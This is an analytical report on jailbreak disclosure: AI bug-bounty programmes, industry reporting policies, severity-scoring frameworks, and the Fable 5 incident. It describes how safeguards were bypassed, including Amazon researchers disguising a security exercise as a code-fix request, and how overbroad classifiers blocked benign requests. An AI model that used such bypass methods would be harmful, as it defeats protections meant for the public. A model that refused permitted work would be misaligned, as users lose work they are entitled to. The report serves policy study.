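### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It mainly covers AI agents, systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent. It also accepts reports of agents taking other harmful actions, if the finder can show plausible and material harm. Leaked proprietary information and ways to evade account bans qualify too.

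OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Such reports are much easier to check than reports of the one-in-a-hundred problems that Google's staff described. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it ten times has about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of never seeing it work. But the threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. If a web page contains an attack that works 10% of the time and a thousand people's agents read the page, the attack will hijack about a hundred of them.

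A few attempts also can't reliably show whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack that works exactly half the time will succeed four times or fewer in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts its analysts make, so a finder whose attack is near the threshold can't predict whether it will pass.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples of unwanted reports are jailbreaks that make the model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. The exclusion also covers more serious jailbreaks, but OpenAI refers people who find them to private programmes that it runs from time to time.

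Under the one general exception to its list, OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An isolated flaw with an obvious fix has a good chance of qualifying, but a persistent class of jailbreaks has a poor one because nobody knows how to fix it. This is reasonable for a programme that pays for information engineers can act on, but it gives people less reason to report persistent weaknesses than ones that are easily fixed.

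### Bounties for biological weapons jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons, but only through separate programmes that people must apply to join. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

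OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran from April to June and covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that, in a new conversation, produced answers to all five questions without triggering moderation. It could pay smaller amounts for partial success. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000, as NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports.

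Anthropic's programme began in August 2024, when the company invited selected researchers to attack safeguards it hadn't yet released (*Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2024). It covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent version that mainly covers biological threats and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public one. Anthropic alone decides the size of each reward, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

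| Programme | What the finder must show | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | One prompt that answers ten questions | Vetted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April to June 2026) | One prompt that answers five questions without triggering moderation | Vetted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (from July 2026) | A universal biology jailbreak | Vetted applicants | $50,000 |
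| Anthropic, biology (2026) | A new universal jailbreak that gives detailed answers | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber (from July 2026) | A possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anyone | None |

The GPT-5.5 bounty avoids most of the problems Google described. OpenAI doesn't have to work out whom a jailbreak might hurt, because it chose dangerous questions in advance. The full reward goes only to the first person who gets all the answers, so OpenAI doesn't have to pay for duplicates or worry about how many other jailbreaks exist. Anthropic pays for every new universal jailbreak, so it still has to decide what counts as new, but few people are likely to find one. Google's objections therefore apply more to paying for jailbreaks in general than to paying for a few carefully chosen ones.

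This design makes the programme's scope very narrow. A prompt that worked on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop didn't meet the terms. Neither did a set of five prompts that each answered one question, although needing five prompts would hardly deter a real attacker. A programme that closes after two months also can't receive variants that people discover later, which is a particular problem with persistent classes of jailbreak. OpenAI removed this time limit when it made the programme permanent.

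The rewards are large enough to attract skilled people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's separate bounty for software flaws pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI therefore offers more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but much less than for the worst ones.

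### Anthropic's other channels

Anthropic's public bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, but they give an email address where people outside the biology programme can still report one. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. This partly contradicts Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak related to biological or chemical weapons. Their complaint still has some force. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days and not to sue people who follow its rules, but the policy doesn't make clear whether either promise applies to jailbreaks.

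In July 2026, when Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it opened a separate programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in that model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report, and its confidentiality terms are much looser than those of the biology programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure, since the US government had just restricted access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports them, and pressure probably explains why the cyber channel exists. But it doesn't necessarily explain why the biology programme remains closed. Anthropic gives participants in that programme a list of harmful questions, and a successful report answers them in detail. The company would have good reason to restrict who sees this material even without outside pressure.

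A report to the cyber channel must also concern something Anthropic wants to block. The company divides cyber requests into four categories. "Prohibited use" includes writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" includes writing code that exploits a vulnerability, which professional testers also do. Fable 5's classifiers should block both. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and "benign use" includes debugging. The classifiers block many low-risk requests and some benign ones only as part of the safety margin. Techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are out of scope because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

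Google and OpenAI also discount harm that people could cause without the model. Google's October 2023 scope table excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was online. This is sensible when a search engine gives the same answer, because blocking the jailbreak then achieves little, but it is risky when the other tool is another AI model. If one company releases a model that can find a certain kind of vulnerability, every other company can treat that ability as already available, however dangerous it is.

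Developers and researchers may also disagree about which safeguard a jailbreak has to defeat. Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken through its safety controls by manipulating prompts. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the technique did not bypass the model's safety classifiers. Both claims could be true, because a prompt might get a model to do something its safety training should have prevented without involving the topics the classifiers cover.

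### How 264 AI companies treat reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how the wider industry handles such reports. They took 264 companies from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for each one's disclosure policy. They found 168 documents, ranging from long bounty rules to a bare contact address. They divided everything these documents said about AI flaws into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To test the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high. They also used archived copies to trace how the policies changed up to August 2025.

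Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop their own models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups:

- The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI flaws. They include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, though companies in this group may still exclude jailbreaks. Eight of them, including OpenAI at the time, offered only an unpaid route outside the main programme.
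- The 115 "silent" companies accept reports but don't mention AI. Some fix AI flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI rules but had repaired a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.
- The 103 "restrictive" companies mostly earn the label by having no channel at all. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust rewards and their criteria. It also publishes a separate table explaining how it rates the severity of AI flaws. Meta has excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it leaves jailbreaks out of scope. They say the same of xAI, now SpaceXAI, whose bounty rules direct reports about model behaviour to a safety email address.

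Only 11 companies in the study mentioned jailbreaks, and three of them (27%) accepted jailbreak reports. If one company changed its policy, that figure would move by nine percentage points, so the percentage matters less than how few companies addressed the subject. By comparison, 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that.

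Piao and colleagues think companies are more willing to accept flaws described by the security rule they break, such as the rule against unauthorised access, than flaws described by the name of a technique. They compare AI models with spelling checkers. Nobody expects the makers of a spelling checker to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive letter. On this view, jailbreaks seem new mainly because people now expect software companies to prevent harmful uses of a working product. The comparison is less convincing for a model that can supply knowledge the user lacks, since a spelling checker adds almost nothing to the harm an abusive letter does.

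The study also records why companies exclude AI flaws of all kinds. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility and four considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem, including OpenAI, which argued that problems with model security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Companies more often exclude AI flaws because they don't regard them as security problems than because they can't fix them, although the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is prominent in public arguments about them.

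Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The researchers also compared the policies with academic papers on AI security and found that the papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks. The number of papers is unclear because the abstract gives 260 and the description of the method gives 359.

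Companies generally changed their policies after researchers had published attacks. For example, researchers described in 2016 how to copy a model by querying it, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and the papers come from four security conferences that favour technical work. A model can also produce toxic or false content without a jailbreak, so the incidents are a poor measure of how much harm jailbreaks cause. The largest developers have also changed their rules since the policy data were collected, through Google's 2025 programme, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber channel, although Google's rules and OpenAI's new bounty still exclude jailbreaks.

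### British advice on bypass programmes

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published advice for developers that want outside help finding jailbreaks. They use the term "safeguard bypass" and distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for reports, from disclosure programmes. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the work as adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the advice draws on AISI's own evaluations of safeguards and its experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

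The two agencies recommend that developers define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They want developers to look for weaknesses internally and deal with any they find before inviting outsiders. They also recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. Such tools would reduce the reproduction problems that Google described.

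According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports may take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several difficult questions open, including how to mitigate the weaknesses people find, how to judge their severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

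The agencies' advice is more useful for running a programme than for deciding whether to have one. The GPT-5.5 bounty had an exceptionally clear scope, as they recommend, but only by excluding almost everything. A broad channel for all jailbreaks would catch more problems but also bring in more vague, trivial or repeated reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, urges companies to decide explicitly whether they accept reports about AI before the number of submissions forces them to. Even a refusal helps the finder, who can then stop waiting and look for another route.

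### Reports that receive no answer

A company can also publish an address for jailbreak reports and then not respond to them. Barton-Cooper says that he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

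Barton-Cooper is describing his own experience, and he and Gleave both have an interest in how developers handle reports. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They are also campaigning for paid, permanent reporting programmes and an independent body to receive reports. That doesn't make the account false, but it is a single case, and xAI may have read the report and acted on it without replying. Silence is still a problem, because a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company has fixed the weakness, rejected the report or never opened it.

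Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that such silence may result partly from fear of lawsuits. If someone later uses a jailbreak to cause serious harm, the victims might sue the developer for negligence. A record that staff had received and assessed a report of that jailbreak would help the victims' case. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that position.

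The incentive is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report for this reason. OpenAI, whose position on the bill is their main example, pays people to report some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. An understaffed safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Ignoring a report still leaves a record, because the finder has a copy of the email and an automated reply confirming that it arrived. A developer that received a detailed warning about a chemical weapon and did nothing might look worse in court than one that investigated and gave reasons for not acting.

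## How severity is scored and a fix is decided

A developer that accepts a jailbreak report must then decide how urgently to act on it. Its engineers may have many other reports to deal with, and a fix can make the product worse for ordinary users. Software companies usually start by scoring a flaw's severity. In June 2026, AI developers had no agreed way to score the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act either. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard severity score for any class of problem that nobody will ever fully solve, so that they can decide what to deal with first.

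The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Hardware and software vendors developed it to meet demand for a uniform method, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. The base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Organisations that use the affected product can then adjust the score for their own circumstances.

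Jailbreaks fit this system badly. They usually leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact, as NVIDIA argues about the CVE definition, so their base score would probably be zero. A useful score has to measure what an attacker can do with the model's answers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive work. Analysts score each jailbreak on four axes:

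- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level answers, or answers that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to tell which.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
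- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code only after days of skilled prompting would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

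Analysts add up the four scores to get a provisional level: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

On a scale like this, adding scores is similar to multiplying the quantities they represent. If each extra point stands for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with one more point for capability gain and one more for breadth is 3 × 3 = 9 times as serious. But a sum, unlike a product, can be high even when one of its terms is zero, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get a high total for being public, broad and easy to use. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

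Analysts can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with other known weaknesses. They might also raise it if there is no near-term mitigation, for instance when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

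This last reason applies to many persistent classes, and it makes sense because attackers will have longer to use a weakness that nobody can fix. It also partly offsets the preference in OpenAI's bounty rules for flaws with an obvious fix. But raising the level is optional, and a developer that does so admits to a more serious problem that it can't yet solve.

The scale ranks jailbreaks by severity but doesn't determine which ones a developer must fix. In June, Anthropic made one specific commitment, to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe. An example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

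### How a score changes over time

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. To illustrate the severity scale, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this vulnerability.

If somebody had used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, but analysts could still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as an example of a single dangerous answer. If somebody used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the scoring would stop at CJS-0 even though the model had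 done the same thing. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by comparison, is still the maximum of 10.

An unfixed jailbreak can become less severe without any action by the developer, because other tools start to offer attackers the same help. Lowering the score is reasonable if attackers really can get that help elsewhere, but it could also encourage a developer to wait instead of attempting a difficult fix for the whole class. Waiting is risky for persistent classes because the developer's own models improve too. A class that unlocks nothing new in this year's model may unlock something in next year's that no other tool can do. Developers would need to rescore persistent classes at every launch, which Anthropic's draft doesn't require.

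A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows about scores 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is on a public forum. The higher score reflects a real increase in risk, but developers have less reason to hurry when the finder stays quiet. The score of 0 is also accurate only if nobody else has found the technique, which the developer usually can't check.

It is also unclear which tools count as already available. Anthropic includes weaker AI models, but many of those have their own safeguards, so an attacker may have to jailbreak them too. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. Finding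 a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one above $14,200.

An analyst could argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 provides no capability gain if it only lets attackers do what they could already do with a jailbroken Grok 4.5 for $58. If developers accept that argument, the weakest safeguards in the industry will set the baseline for every developer.

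### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use, so it had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

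Amazon's researchers then used their jailbreak to get several vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit out of Fable 5. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they presented a security exercise as a request to fix code. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

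Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi K2.7 is probably the most important of these because it is an open model, which people can run without a developer monitoring them.

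If these results are right, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would be CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published soon afterwards. Anthropic fixed it anyway, working with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false positives. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

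Anthropic's measure of severity can't explain why this jailbreak got such a quick and costly fix. A more likely reason is that the company couldn't offer its best public model to anyone while the controls were in force. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Other sources confirm the main events and give the government's reasons in general terms. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had ended and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had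 asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

None of this confirms Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic itself supplied the comparison with weaker models, the 99% figure and the statement that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agree that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and called the US response outsized, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

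FAR.AI's test is better evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are strong, because FAR.AI ran it independently. But FAR.AI ran the test after the repair and looked for universal jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how serious Amazon's narrower finding was. A failed search also doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol either, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

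### What the comparison with weaker models leaves out

Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the answers in Amazon's report, but those answers are only examples of what the jailbreak can do. The capability gain would have been much higher if the same technique could also have made Fable 5 find a vulnerability that no other model can find. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which leaves open whether a different request could have exposed them. To find out, testers would need to use the technique on harder targets and compare the results with those of an unguarded model.

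The government may also have been concerned about what future jailbreaks could unlock, which the scale doesn't measure. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. Techzine quotes a claim that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours. To someone who believes that claim, even a harmless jailbreak could be a worrying sign that the safeguards might fail more seriously. An official deciding whether a model should be on the market might care more about that risk than about what a jailbreak has unlocked so far, which is what Anthropic scores.

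Anthropic's own categories also make the severity of the finding debatable. The company described the work the jailbreak allowed as routine and defensive. But its July list puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build on public vulnerability reports. The list makes an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but not for writing exploits. A short demonstration is less dangerous than a finished attack tool, so "minor" may still be the right word.

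### The cost of the safety margin

If a jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the developer blocks as a precaution, the obvious repair is to block even more of them. But a wider margin creates more ways to get past a block without reaching anything dangerous. A wide margin should therefore produce many reports of minor jailbreaks, and each repair may widen it further.

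Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. When the writer asked "What is protein?", the system switched to a less capable model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false positives in biology but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

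In the week of the launch, Anthropic also apologised for safeguards that limited how Fable 5 could be used to develop advanced language models. Users couldn't see when these safeguards were active. Fortune (2026) reports that the company decided to make them visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Visibility matters because users can't report a false positive, or take their work to another model, if they don't know a safeguard has affected the answer.

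According to Tech Jacks Solutions, early data from Anthropic showed that the classifier diverted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and an average can hide a heavy burden on people in a few fields. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 answered 93.18% correctly and ranked second. When testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Much of this drop probably comes from the biology and chemistry filters, so it doesn't measure how much the cyber safeguards hinder users.

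The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. If the combined rate of 22.0% is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show exactly how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate.

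The CJS scale doesn't include any of these drawbacks. Suppose a new classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand of 10 million daily coding requests, or 10,000 a day. That might be acceptable for stopping a critical jailbreak but seems excessive for one that gives attackers nothing new. A developer needs both this kind of estimate and a severity score to decide sensibly whether to fix a jailbreak.

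### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the press reported on a similar framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware describes version 1.0 as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but says it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

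The Forum kept the four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft | Version 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level answers, or a large saving of time for experts | Cyber abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
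| Zero for capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on one vulnerability | Works on one action or target, with no way to adapt it |
| Zero for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Top score for discovery | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up |

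To apply the new top score for capability gain, analysts have to compare the jailbroken model with an unguarded one. This comparison takes into account that many jailbreaks make a model less capable, as the tests of Anthropic's classifiers found. But usually only the developer has an unguarded version, so outside researchers would struggle to check the score.

According to Tom's Hardware, a technique no longer scores zero for discovery just because it is secret. This would be an improvement, because a technique that a beginner could find in an afternoon is dangerous even if the first person to report it doesn't make it public. Publishing a hard-to-find technique would still raise its score.

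The Forum also stresses that a zero for capability gain doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. Anthropic's word "informational" could easily lead readers to think otherwise. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions a provision for raising the score of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. If the Forum dropped that provision, its ratings would give persistence less weight than Anthropic's do.

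### Scales that measure something else

Microsoft already had its own table for rating flaws in AI systems. According to Kumari, the company holds that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak of a chatbot with no access to other systems may produce only offensive text. The same jailbreak could be much worse in an agent that can read customer records and send emails.

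This approach works well for a company protecting its own systems, but it is less useful for a public model that attackers consult for expertise, because the developer may never learn what the attackers did with the answers. Anthropic's scale covers this case better, but it has no axis for the systems a customer has connected to the model. A business that builds agents would probably need both assessments.

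0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, uses a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the score as

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F),

where V is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models, R is the share of harmful subjects it works on, and F is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95.

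A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject but affects only one model, the most dangerous one available, would score 6.65 (V is 0.2, M is 0.1, and R and F are both 1). That is slightly less than 0DIN's example, even though this jailbreak could do far more harm. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that reveals only what anyone could find with a search engine would still get the full score if it worked everywhere.

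0DIN's formula has an advantage for persistent classes because it accounts for how many vendors' models a technique works on. A technique that works on several probably exploits a weakness they share, which one company can't remove from the whole industry. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has an axis for the number of vendors affected. 0DIN's scores are also easier to reproduce because three of the four terms come from simple counts. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* describes the framework as the main basis for sorting the hundreds of reports the organisation receives each month, a task in which speed and consistency are very important.

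### Whether two scorers would agree

The developer usually scores a jailbreak of its own model, and it has an interest in a low score. That interest is stronger if governments use the score to decide whether to intervene, one of the uses Anthropic proposes. The floor stops a developer from lowering a level after the calculation, but scorers can still be lenient on the individual axes.

Capability gain matters most here because an analyst who scores it 0 stops at CJS-0, while one who scores it 1 adds up all four scores and might reach a much higher level. Two analysts who agree on everything else could easily split this way if they disagree about whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question, and because the baseline moves,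 analysts have to answer it again for every jailbreak report.

The wording of Anthropic's draft could cause other disagreements about scores. A technique that is very easy to find should get the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential should get 0, but some techniques are both. The draft also gives a low score for ease of weaponisation to jailbreaks that need many retries and skilled prompting, so it is unclear how to score an automated attack, which can need many retries but very little human effort.

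Developers could find out how serious these problems are by having several people, including some from outside the company, independently score the same jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft contains no such test. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, which would be a good opportunity to run the test. A government body such as CAISI, which already tests Anthropic's safeguards, could also score the most disputed cases. Amazon would be a less obvious choice because it found the jailbreak that prompted the scale and is helping to draft it.

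### What a cyber scale misses in biology

Both frameworks cover only cyber jailbreaks, and their assumptions don't transfer well to biological weapons. Anthropic gives its top capability-gain score only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level answers or help experts. In biology, a major concern is the novice who needs reliable help at every step. A jailbreak that provided this help might be extremely dangerous even if it added little to what an expert already knows.

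The falling score in the Log4Shell example is also harder to justify for pathogens. Once a software flaw is public, vendors can patch it and scanners can detect it, so the information becomes less useful to attackers. People can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a server. If a second model starts giving out the same dangerous instructions, the first model's contribution may be scored lower even though the total danger has grown.

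Scoring the answers is also harder. An analyst can run attack code on a test machine to see whether it works, but checking instructions for a biological weapon would require scarce expertise and, in some cases, laboratory work that nobody should do just to score a report. Analysts would often have to rely on experts' opinions of whether an answer looked correct.

A low score for jailbreaks that need persistence could also be misleading, because someone who plans to spend months building a weapon may be willing to spend weeks on the prompts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by the safety company Gray Swan.

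## Software flaws that vendors declined to fix

Software vendors were declining to fix reported flaws long before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Some of those flaws have been public for years, so it is possible to see how attackers used them, whether vendors later changed their decisions, and how much the changes helped.

Vendors usually give at least one of five reasons for declining, and AI developers use several of them too:

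- The flaw crosses no security boundary. If an attack only works for someone who already controls the whole computer, the vendor may see no line left to defend.
- The severity is too low. The vendor accepts that the flaw is real but puts it below the threshold for a security update.
- The product is out of support. Microsoft ended support for nearly all editions of Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, so someone who finds a flaw that affects only Windows 10 can't count on a fix.
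- The behaviour is intended. In April 2024, researchers reported that Windows fails to warn users about certain unsafe actions involving ZIP archives. Microsoft replied two weeks later that this was by design, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows ZIP File Insufficient UI Warning Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).
- The fix costs too much, whether in engineering time, lost speed or customers' software that stops working.

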